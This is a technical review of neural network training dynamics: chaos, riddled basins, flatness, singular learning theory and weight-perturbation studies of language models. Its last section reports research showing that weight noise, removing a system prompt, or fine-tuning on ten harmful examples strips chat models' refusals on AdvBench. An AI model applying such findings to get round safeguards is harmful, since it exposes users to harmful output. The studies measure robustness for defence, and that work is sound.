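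In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied perturbations of size 10⁻⁷ at different times during training. For VGG-16, another image classifier, barriers appeared only if the perturbation came before about step 2,500, and only after training had passed that step. For ResNet-20, the transition came between steps 100 and 500, which roughly agrees with the timing Kwok and colleagues found.

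Since a barrier can also separate networks that compute the same function, Kwok and colleagues tried to match the neurons of the two copies, but this did not lower the barriers. Copies with higher barriers between them also differed more in their activations near the output. The matching could have missed a better alignment, but Zhou and colleagues compared the outputs, which is more direct evidence, and found that copies perturbed early disagreed on a large share of test images. These copies therefore computed different functions.

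Kwok and colleagues found that the training recipe changed the sensitivity, but no setting they tried removed it. Larger batches, slower learning-rate warmup, and a wider, shallower network made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Even when they combined the wider network with slower warmup, perturbations at initialisation led to barriers.

Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning than randomly initialised ones, but longer pre-training did not always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. On two of the five language tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. OLMo, a more recent text-generating model, also became less stable with longer pre-training when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics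 problems. They suspect that long pre-training makes the weights brittle, but have not tested this.

### Chaos at different learning rates

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaotic systems, where nearby paths separate exponentially. Kwok and colleagues saw sensitivity, but neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. Researchers have found exponential separation in a much smaller network, but only at high learning rates.

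*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024), from the Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Physics and Complex Systems, follows pairs of training runs whose starting points differ by about 10⁻⁸ per weight. The network has 83 parameters and sorts iris flowers into three species from four measurements. Each run used full batches so that training was deterministic.

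| Learning rate | Loss | Distance between neighbouring runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | falls steadily | grows slowly and irregularly, not exponentially |
| 1 | rises and falls, then ends close to zero | grows exponentially at first, then levels off, often oscillating |
| 5 | alternates between nearly periodic and irregular phases | sensitive for some starts, no clear evidence for others |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the runs drifted apart no matter how small the initial difference was. The group's preferred explanation is that cross-entropy keeps pushing the weights outwards, as in the earlier single-weight classifier, but in a slightly different direction in each run.

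At a learning rate of 1, the average Lyapunov exponent over 500 starts was about 0.33 per step, so a difference of 10⁻⁸ would grow to order 1 in about 56 steps. This average is biased upwards because it excludes about a tenth of the runs, which either fitted an exponential poorly or had an exponent below 0.05. The growth was also temporary, because the loss still went to nearly zero. The runs were sensitive to their starts early in training, but this does not show that they ended on a chaotic attractor.

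The outcome of training can also be hard to predict from the learning rate. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, cite two earlier discoveries of fractals in training. Kolen and Pollack found them in maps of how fast training converges from different initial weights. In 2024, Sohl-Dickstein found that the border between settings for which training converges and settings for which it diverges is fractal, and that the best-performing settings lie near it. Both are ordinary fractals with zero volume, like the Cantor set above, so almost every starting point or setting has a neighbourhood, though perhaps a tiny one, in which the outcome stays the same. Ly and Gong claim that the basins of neural networks can be riddled, which would leave no such neighbourhood.

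### A riddled basin with four weights

Ly and Gong first demonstrate riddling in a network with two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ½·[v₁·tanh(√2·u₁x) + v₂·tanh(√2·u₂x)]

The network has two tanh neurons and four weights, and it trains on eight pairs of random numbers by full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. If the neurons start with equal weights, u₁ = u₂ and v₁ = v₂, they receive equal gradients and stay equal throughout training. These settings form a plane in the four-dimensional parameter space. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the settings where the neurons have opposite weights form a second plane that training never leaves. Most random starts approach one of these two planes, and at high learning rates some diverge to infinity.

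A plane of this kind has a riddled basin if three conditions hold. The plane must contain a chaotic attractor that draws in typical paths from outside the plane. Some exceptional periodic paths inside the attractor must repel nearby paths away from the plane. And there must be another attractor for the escaping paths to reach. In the map above, the line y = 0 meets the first two conditions. Typical paths approach the line, but the periodic path through x = 6/7, 5/7 and 3/7 repels in the y direction because each cycle multiplies y by 1.5·1.5·0.5 = 1.125.

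Ly and Gong set the learning rate to 2.7 in the latest version of their paper. One Lyapunov exponent is positive within the plane of equal neurons, so the motion there is chaotic. The exponents for directions out of the plane are negative, so typical nearby paths approach the plane.

The repelling periodic paths are inferred from fluctuations in the growth rate of small displacements away from the plane. In the first version, at a learning rate of 2.5, a long path was cut into segments. The displacements grew over about 25% of 32-step segments, but only 0.8% of 512-step segments. They shrink on average over the long run, but a start near the plane can escape if it meets an unusually long phase of growth. Maps of where each start ended showed the basins of the two planes interwoven at every magnification tested.

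The latest version gives an uncertainty exponent of 0.080 for this network. Halving the uncertain fraction therefore requires

2^(1/0.080) = 2^12.5 ≈ 5,800

times the precision. The first version had an exponent of 0.0126, for which the same calculation gives a factor of almost 10²⁴. Prediction is hard in either case, but only the older figure puts an improvement beyond any conceivable measurement.

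At a learning rate of 2.5, a path that started inside the plane stayed on the supposed chaotic attractor for about 94,000 steps and then diverged. A set that typical paths eventually leave is not an attractor, and the states that lead to it do not form a permanent basin. Ly and Gong instead took the divergence as an illustration that the outcome is uncomputable.

Riddling also depends on the learning rate. At 0.1, there was no riddling. At 1, the basins were partly riddled and partly solid. At 3, the chaotic motion became temporary, and starting points that led to divergence were scattered throughout.

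### The evidence from deep networks

Ly and Gong then trained roughly 500,000 larger networks to look for the same pattern. Their main example is VGG-12, an image classifier that they reduced to 12,036 weights. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, with half of the training labels deliberately wrong. The wrong labels make the task harder and speed up a process in which some neurons lose all their weights. Ly and Gong defined a run's outcome by which neurons had lost all their weights after 30 passes through the data.

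Training from a 255 by 255 grid of starting points, with the same mini-batches in the same order, led to 1,772 closely intermixed destinations. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, so specifying the starting point more precisely did not make the destination more predictable. The exponent was the same on ordinary processors, which reproduce a run exactly, and on graphics processors, which introduce small errors. Even flipping the last binary digit of one weight could change the destination. About 61% of the networks with one flipped digit reached the most common destination, so the probability that exactly one of two such networks reached it was 2·0.607·0.393, or 48%.

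Networks that reach different destinations can still compute the same function. If three neurons vanish in a layer of ten, there are 120 possible destinations, but reordering the neurons can turn one into another without changing the network's outputs. The latest version therefore also measures churn, the share of inputs for which two trained networks give different outputs, and fits an exponent to it.

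| Network and task | Learning rate | Average churn | Exponent for churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-12, digits with correct labels | 0.1 | 3.5% | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| VGG-12, digits with correct labels | 0.001 | about 0.4% | – |
| BERT, film reviews | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 27% | −0.001 ± 0.004 |
| BERT, film reviews | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | – |

The pattern does not depend on the label noise, since the exponent for destinations was also close to zero (−0.003 ± 0.007) when the labels were correct. Ly and Gong also tested other variants, including networks with ReLU units and residual networks, and used 32 measures of how similar two networks are.

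The comparison between learning rates is limited evidence about the shape of the basins. A rate 100 or 500 times lower moves the weights much less in the same number of steps, so two copies that start close together will tend to stay close whatever that shape is. For BERT, a churn of 27% means that the runs misjudged at least 13.5% of the reviews on average, because each review is either positive or negative and one network must be wrong whenever two disagree.

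A near-zero exponent does not establish riddling either. Suppose that differences between runs grow by a factor of e^λ per step, and that in each step a run commits to a destination with a small probability κ, after which nothing can change it. Two starts that differ by ε separate after about ln(1/ε)/λ steps, and can end differently only if they are still uncommitted by then. This gives

f(ε) ∝ e^(−κ·ln(1/ε)/λ) = ε^(κ/λ)

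If λ is 0.33, as in the iris network, and there is one commitment every 2,000 steps on average, the exponent is 0.0015. This is indistinguishable from zero in an experiment with an error of ±0.002. But here every committed run lies in a solid part of its basin, so the basins have fractal borders and are not riddled.

The flat curve for VGG-12 fits this account well. The uncertain fraction did not fall at all as the perturbations shrank by ten orders of magnitude, whereas the four-weight network's exponent of 0.080 would have reduced it about sixfold. Thirty passes through MNIST in batches of 128 take about 14,000 steps, enough for an average growth rate of only 0.0016 per step to turn a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ into one of size 1. If the difference grows that large before the destinations are settled, every perturbation in the tested range has the same effect.

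The timing experiments also suggest that the outcome becomes fixed during training, at least under ordinary training schedules. In a riddled basin, some points arbitrarily close to the attractor lead elsewhere. Halfway through training ResNet-20, however, only very large perturbations led to barriers. Kwok and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily towards zero, which stops the weights from changing at the end, while Ly and Gong kept it constant. Repeating the late perturbations with a constant learning rate would be a better test of riddling in deep networks.

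Ly and Gong have made their claim more cautious. In the first version of their paper, they stated that realistic deep networks meet the mathematical conditions for riddling. In the latest, they describe their findings in these networks as "riddling-like", and the code released with it in 2026 has "fractal" in its title where the paper had "riddled". The conditions are established only for the four-weight network. In deep networks, Ly and Gong have shown vanishing neurons, intermixed destinations and exponents near zero. Riddling would explain these results, but other mechanisms could too.

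The first version also proposed a general trade-off between performance and reproducibility, because VGG-12 performed best at the learning rate where its outcomes were least predictable. The latest version reports that this trade-off does not appear when the labels are correct.

It also called the outcome of training undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can predict the destination correctly for almost all starting points. Even for a truly riddled basin, such a result applies to the limit of infinitely long training. A real run has a fixed number of steps, so on a deterministic machine anyone can find its outcome by carrying them out, though there may be no faster way to predict it.

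### What remains predictable

Average measures such as test accuracy and training loss vary much less than the individual networks do. In the VGG-12 grid, the networks reached 1,772 different destinations, but their test accuracy was 97.6 ± 0.5%. This figure excludes the runs in which all the weights shrank towards zero, which did no better than guessing. Kwok and colleagues' standard ResNet-20 runs ended with a test accuracy of 89% and a training loss of 0.13 ± 0.01, despite perturbations of many sizes at many times.

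The amount of variation between runs is also predictable. Ly and Gong compared groups of 100 VGG-12 runs that differed by a single bit, by larger perturbations, or by entirely new random weights. Test accuracy varied by about the same amount in each group. A researcher can therefore use earlier runs to estimate the next run's likely accuracy and its uncertainty. Measuring the next run's initial weights more precisely would barely improve that estimate.

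Accuracy limits how often two networks can disagree, but only loosely. Two networks that each classify 97.6% of images correctly can disagree on at most 4.8% of them, and two that classify 89% correctly can disagree on up to 22%. Neither number can be used to predict which images the next network will misclassify.

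## Flatness, volume and degeneracy of minima

Researchers have looked for a quantity they can compute from a network alone to judge how well it will do on new data. They have focused most on the width of the solution, meaning how far the weights can move before the loss rises by some small amount.

### Three measures of width

For a single weight w, the losses L = w² and L = w⁴ both have their minimum at 0. The loss is at most 0.0001 when w is within 0.01 of the minimum for w², and within 0.1 for w⁴, so the low-loss intervals have widths 0.02 and 0.2.

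Curvature, the second derivative at the minimum, is 2 for w² and 0 for w⁴. Volume is the size of the region where the loss is at most a chosen tolerance ε. Here that region is an interval, with width 2·ε^(1/2) for w² and 2·ε^(1/4) for w⁴. The exponents ½ and ¼ describe how fast the volume shrinks with ε, and are the local learning coefficients of the two minima. A third loss, w²/10,000, shows that these measures can disagree.

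| | w² | w⁴ | w²/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 2 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Width at loss 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Width at loss 10⁻¹² | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Local learning coefficient | ½ | ¼ | ½ |

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, w²/10,000 has the widest interval. Below 10⁻⁸, w⁴ has the widest, as its lower coefficient implies.

For networks with many weights, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the general law. Near a minimum, the volume of weights with a loss at most ε above it is

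V(ε) ≈ C·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, C a constant and m a whole number called the multiplicity. In simple cases one can find λ by adding up directions. As Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, explain, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and a completely flat one adds nothing.

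Every minimum of the two-weight network has one quadratic and one flat direction, so λ = ½. If the correct answer for the input 1 is 0 instead of 1, the loss is zero on both weight axes. The coefficient is still ½, but m = 2 at the origin, where the axes cross. If we also force the two weights to be equal, the network becomes f(x) = w²·x with loss ½w⁴, and λ drops to ¼.

### The claim that flat minima generalise

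Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, trace the claim that flat minima generalise better to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who in 1997 described a flat minimum as a large region of weights with similarly small error. One argument for the claim is based on the number of bits needed to write the solution down. Placing a weight between −1 and 1 in an interval of width 0.02 means choosing among 100 intervals, which takes about 6.6 bits. In a flatter minimum, where an interval of width 0.2 is precise enough, it takes only about 3.3 bits. A network that fits its data and has a short description has probably found a regularity and not just memorised the examples.

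Dinh et al. objected in 2017 that sharp minima can generalise too. In the two-weight network, for example, multiplying w1 by 4 and dividing w2 by 4 moves the minimum from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25). The network still computes f(x) = x, so it generalises as before, but its sharpness rises from 2 to about 16.1. A factor of 100 would raise it to about 10,000. Sharpness therefore cannot determine how well a function generalises unless something fixes the scale of the weights.

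One reply is to measure changes relative to the weights. If w1 becomes w1·(1 + e₁) and w2 becomes w2·(1 + e₂), the loss near any minimum is about ½(e₁ + e₂)². Its curvature is 2 at every minimum on the curve, so rescaling no longer changes it. But purely relative changes cannot move a weight away from zero, so in the network trained to output 0, the minimum (3, 0) has a relative curvature of 0, although its ordinary curvature is 9. Ji and colleagues compromise by measuring each weight's movement against the typical size of the weights in the same matrix.

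Another reply is that training reaches only some of the rescaled copies. With a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent cannot settle at (4, 0.25), because of the 2/η condition. Sharpness could then still correlate with generalisation among trained networks, but it would partly reflect the learning rate. Scherlis and Belrose consider the link between flatness and generalisation fairly robust despite the counterexamples, and note that it has led to optimisers that search for flat minima.

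Volume also depends on the scale of the weights. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss strip is 0.02 wide at (1, 1) and only 0.007 wide at (4, 0.25). The local learning coefficient is ½ at both points. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse near the minimum, so the rescaling objection does not apply to it.

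All three measures can fail at once on shifted data. For the earlier classifier of shapes and backgrounds, the shape-only solution (1, 0) and the background-only solution (0, 1) have the same curvature, surrounding low-loss volume and learning coefficient. Therefore, no measure of width computed from the training loss can predict which solution will be correct when shape and background indicate different labels.

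### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose estimate how likely it is that random initial weights would behave like a given trained network. They move from the trained weights in a straight line in a random direction until the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, reaches 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into a volume. They weight the volume by the initialisation distribution because ordinary volume can be infinite, as it is for the strip around w1·w2 = 1, which extends indefinitely along both axes.

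Sampling in random directions badly underestimates the volume of an elongated region. Suppose an ellipsoid has 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 100. The distance to the surface in a random direction is nearly always about 1.4, but a sphere of equal volume has a radius of 10. The typical estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 7 per dimension, or 850 orders of magnitude in total. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often, using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already computes. Since the method is very unlikely to overestimate by much, they treat the larger of two estimates as the better one.

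For Pythia-31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability at about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). This is lower than the chance of reproducing the exact network by choosing every bit of 31 million 32-bit numbers at random, which is about one in 10^(3.0 × 10⁸). Some trained weights may lie far outside the range typical at initialisation, which would make the true probability very small. The method may also miss most of the volume, and Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are.

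To test generalisation, they compared two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, both trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of images. By the end, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they measured it on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. But for much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps. Volume can thus be used to identify a network deliberately trained to generalise badly, but it's less clear that it can be used to rank ordinary networks, which differ much less.

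### Singular learning theory

Classical statistics usually assumes that different parameters describe different probability distributions, and that every small change to the parameters changes the distribution. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models that break these assumptions. Neural networks break them because slightly rescaling w1 and w2 in opposite directions does not change the function, which gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue.

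If all solutions had only this kind of freedom, one could remove it by choosing better coordinates. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, tells Filan that the theory is interesting because different solutions have different amounts of freedom. For example, λ is 5 if the loss near a minimum is a sum of ten squares, but 4 if the sum includes only eight of the ten variables, which leaves the weights free to move in two directions.

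The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights. After n examples, it makes the probability of each setting proportional to its prior times e^(−nL). Weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have then lost nearly all their probability. The region that keeps it has a volume of about n^(−λ), so the whole solution keeps a total proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy,

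F = n·L + λ·ln n

The solution with the lowest free energy has most of the posterior probability. Among solutions with equal loss, this is the one with the lowest λ, as *Patterning* (2026) also states.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50, and solution B has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 20. After 10,000 examples, the free energy is about 561 for A and 304 for B, so B is far more probable. A's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while its disadvantage in complexity grows only like ln n. They balance when

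0.002·n = 30·ln n

which happens at about 180,000 examples. With 5% more data than that, A is already more than ten million times as probable as B, so the change is abrupt. Murfet and his colleagues call such a jump a phase transition.

The coefficient also helps predict generalisation. Averaged over data sets, a Bayesian learner's extra loss on new data from the same source is about λ/n. For λ = 50 and n = 200,000 examples, this is 0.00025 nats. The classical formula replaces λ with half the number of weights, which gives 2.5 nats for a million weights. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents this difference as an explanation of why large networks do not overfit as badly as classical theory predicts.

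### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume of low-loss weights exactly for a large network. The usual estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced, samples weights near the trained ones by taking gradient steps with added noise. Low-loss weights are more likely to appear, and a penalty of ½γ times the squared distance from the trained weights w* keeps the samples nearby. The estimate is

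λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the samples − L(w*))

where β scales how strongly the sampler favours low loss. Without the penalty, an ideal sampler would visit w with probability proportional to e^(−nβL). For L = w² the average loss is then 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = ½, and for L = w⁴ it is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = ¼. Both are correct.

The penalty changes these values. From the formula that Ji and colleagues give for quadratic losses, a direction with curvature μ contributes

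½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models. With these settings, the loss w² would contribute 0.08 instead of ½, and only directions with curvature well above 10 would count fully. The estimator therefore roughly counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold that the researcher sets.

Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which they list among the method's problems. They also note that the estimates depend on β in ways nobody fully understands, and that the sampler's convergence theorems do not cover all neural networks. They therefore mainly compare checkpoints of the same model at fixed settings. A single estimate for their largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

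### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate through the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | to predict the next token from the current one alone |
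| 900–6,500 | to use a token's position, and to complete common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

Many of these changes are barely visible in the loss curve. The estimated coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, although the model was developing new internal mechanisms. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

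A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, then learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000. After that, many weights in its normalisation layers shrank to zero and the estimated coefficient fell, so the solution became simpler by this measure. Over the same period, its performance on typical inputs kept improving, but it got worse at learning from the examples when the inputs were unusually large.

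Hoogland and colleagues also computed Hessian statistics for this second model, but these did not show the stage boundaries clearly. The stages and abilities are still linked only by their timing. The researchers chose the metrics to suit each task and call their evidence preliminary. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although the coefficient is defined only at a minimum.

### Larger models

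Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimator on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights by comparing its estimates with how compressible the models were. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding. Linear fits to this relation had R² of at least 0.98 over selected ranges of checkpoints.

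This agreement is limited evidence for the estimator, because both quantities mostly rise during training and would correlate even if they had nothing else in common. The theory also predicts a specific number of bits per weight, (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of weights. With λ = 500, a billion weights and ε = 0.5, this is less than a millionth of a bit, but storing a rounded weight takes at least one bit. The experiment therefore supports the estimator's ordering of checkpoints within a model, but not its values of λ.

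Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints on a task that requires predicting the correct closing bracket. They removed or altered the outputs of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers) and identified 26 as responsible for the task. They then measured the loss around each component's weights, within a region where the model's predictions hardly changed. The loss was the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

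Inside that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic. In a typical case, the fourth-power terms changed the estimate by only 0.03%. The curvatures ranged continuously from steep to flat, so the count of steep directions kept growing as the threshold fell, and no single number could be called the coefficient. Scherlis and Belrose had found something similar in Pythia-31M, where the volume shrank with an exponent of about half the number of weights, as it would if every direction were quadratic.

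The usual sampler left this region. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. A penalty strong enough to prevent this made the result depend only on the penalty. Such estimates may still reflect the landscape farther out, but not the small neighbourhood that the theory describes.

The geometry was somewhat related to function. At the final checkpoint, ranking components by their estimated coefficients gave an order similar to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced that component's effect with the median effect over all components, so most of the correlation reflects a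 trend across the whole model.

### SGD does not sample the posterior

The free energy formula describes Bayesian learning. Murfet says in the interview that extending it to SGD has no rigorous justification, and Hoogland describes the Bayesian learner as an idealised model whose predictions need testing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD.

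The posterior and gradient flow can weight the same minima differently. Suppose a single weight has two minima with zero loss, one shaped like w² and the other like w⁴, and the top of the ridge between them lies exactly in the middle of the starting range. After 10,000 examples, the posterior probability of the w⁴ minimum is about ten times that of the w² minimum, because the region with loss below 1/n is 0.2 wide around the w⁴ minimum and 0.02 wide around the other. Gradient flow from a uniform random start ends at each minimum half the time, because its endpoint depends on the sizes of the basins of attraction, which need not match the volumes of the low-loss regions.

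Even within one valley, the posterior differs from the distribution of training runs. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 4, the posterior is twice as wide along the first. Gradient flow shrinks the distance from the minimum by factors of e^(−t) and e^(−4t), so runs that start equally spread out in both directions are about 8,000 times more spread out along the first by time 3. Scherlis and Belrose use this kind of argument to reject the idea that training samples from the posterior. Adding equal noise in every direction would eventually restore the posterior, but SGD's noise is unequal and can bias training towards certain minima.

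They consider a weaker claim plausible, that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume under the initial distribution. The example with two minima shows that this claim does not follow from gradient descent alone, so whether it holds depends on what real landscapes are like. Some evidence supports it. Chiang et al. picked random weights until a network fit its training data, and on very simple tasks such networks generalised much like ones trained by gradient descent. Mingard et al. found evidence that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling.

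Chen et al. (2023) directly compared Bayesian learning and SGD in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. As Hoogland and colleagues report, both processes jumped between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated coefficient jumped at the same time. In both, the loss fell as the coefficient rose, the tradeoff predicted by the free energy formula. But the Bayesian learner received more examples over time while SGD took more steps on a fixed data set, and the theory does not establish how many steps correspond to one example.

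The transformers fit this pattern less well because their estimated λ sometimes fell. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

### Objections to the theory

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. He accepts that SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling, but disputes the inference from a low learning coefficient to a simple function. His example is a degree-four polynomial with 15 parameters. Its constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He claims this model favours x⁴ over the zero function.

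The example does not work as he describes it. With squared error and inputs spread over an interval, each of the five terms adds ½ to λ, whether or not its value is zero. Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2, and their multiplicities, 11 for the zero function and 7 for x⁴, slightly favour the zero function. But a smaller example supports his general point. In the model f(x) = w²·x, the function f(x) = 0 has λ = ¼ and f(x) = x has λ = ½. In the model f(x) = (1 − w²)·x, these values are swapped, so which function counts as simple depends on how the model turns weights into functions.

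The first reply under Skalse's post accepts this, explaining that λ measures how complex a function is to represent with a given model's parameters and was never meant to measure complexity independent of the model. This makes the theory consistent but leaves the original puzzle partly unsolved, since it must still be shown that real architectures devote more of their parameter space to functions that generalise. Skalse thinks they do, and that this explains generalisation without the rest of the theory. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* responds that such an explanation also involves studying singular models, so it could count as part of the theory.

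Skalse's other main objection concerns the limit of infinite data, in which the posterior concentrates at the most degenerate points. The two-weight network trained to output 0 shows how slow this can be. If both weights range from −1 to 1, then after a million examples about 39% of the posterior is near the crossing of the axes, with both weights within 0.1 of zero. Reaching 90% would take around 10³⁹ examples. Convergence is faster when the solutions differ in λ and not only in multiplicity.

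Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the errors at finite n can be very large for networks with many weights. The free energy formula leaves out a constant for each solution. In the earlier example, making this constant 300 higher for A than for B moves the switch from 180,000 examples to about 340,000. A difference of 300 would be small in a model with billions of weights.

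Vaintrob also points out that only exact degeneracy affects the limit. For L = 0.01w² + w⁴, the width of the interval where L < ε shrinks like ε^(1/4) while ε is well above 0.0002, but like ε^(1/2) well below it. The learning coefficient is therefore ½, even though the loss behaves like w⁴ at the larger tolerances. For a real network, one would also need to know the tolerance at which the width matters, which the learning coefficient, as a limit, does not provide.

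## How trained language models respond to changes in their weights

The measures of width in the previous section describe how far the weights can move before the loss rises. Researchers can also measure how far a trained language model's weights can move before a change appears in a particular behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or solving maths problems. They usually add random noise to every weight, run the altered model on a fixed set of prompts and score its answers, then repeat with more noise. The stable-behaviour region for that behaviour is the set of weight settings around the trained model where the score hardly changes.

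In the two-weight network, suppose the behaviour is that an input of 1 gives an output that rounds to 1, which requires w1·w2 to be between 0.5 and 1.5. Starting from (1, 1), raising both weights equally takes the product out of this range after a distance of 0.32, while raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount does so only after a distance of 1. The loss starts to rise immediately in both cases, but the rounded output stays the same until the product leaves the range.

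### The safety basin

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "safety basin". The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each test they drew a random direction d, scaled each layer's part of it to the length of that layer's weight vector, and moved the weights from θ to θ + αd. At α = 0.5, the change in each layer is half as long as the layer's original weight vector. They then gave the altered model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack.

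For all four models, the share of successful attacks stayed close to its original level while α was small, then jumped. In larger models, it stayed close to that level over a wider range of α. Scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, instead declined gradually as the noise grew.

Peng and colleagues summarised each model's results in a score called VISAGE. If A(α) is the percentage of attacks that succeed,

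VISAGE = average of 100 − A(α) for α between −0.5 and 0.5

Peng and colleagues average the VISAGE score over three random directions. Its formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds, so, read literally, it does not measure the region's width. A model that refuses everything up to a cutoff in α and nothing beyond it would score 100 whether the cutoff was 0.1 or 0.4. They describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure.

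They also propose using the score to estimate, before any fine-tuning, how well a model's refusals will survive it. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, 85% of attacks succeeded against Llama 2 and 89% against Vicuna. The model with the higher score resisted more attacks, as predicted, but a random guess between two models would be right half the time, and both had lost most of their refusals.

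The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Removing these instructions lowered an early Mistral model's score from 74 to 21, with its weights unchanged. A region of stable behaviour therefore depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

### A flat floor and a sudden collapse

Chen, Wei and colleagues extended the experiment to other abilities in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). They mainly tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They measured refusals on AdvBench, general knowledge on MMLU, school maths on GSM8K and programming on HumanEval. They used noise with the same standard deviation σ for every weight.

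With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 100% up to σ = 0.001. The maths score stayed at 84% and the MMLU score at 76% up to σ = 0.0015. The programming score fell slowly at first and then collapsed:

| Noise per weight (σ) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 11% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues write that scores inside the region are "literally unchanged". That fits the first three scores at low noise, but the programming score fell 14 points before the steep drop began.

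The region grew with model size across six Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear floor, and its scores changed smoothly. The largest, with 32 billion, tolerated nearly twice as much noise per weight as the 7-billion model. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d, so the largest model tolerated a displacement about four times as long. The comparison is approximate because models can differ in the typical size of their weights, and Chen and colleagues, unlike Peng and colleagues, did not adjust the noise for this.

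To check that a few random directions are representative, Chen and colleagues treated each direction as a trial in which the safety score either stays exactly the same or changes. They report with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. A run of 50 unchanged scores would be enough to support this claim, because it would happen only about 0.5% of the time if the true share were 90%.

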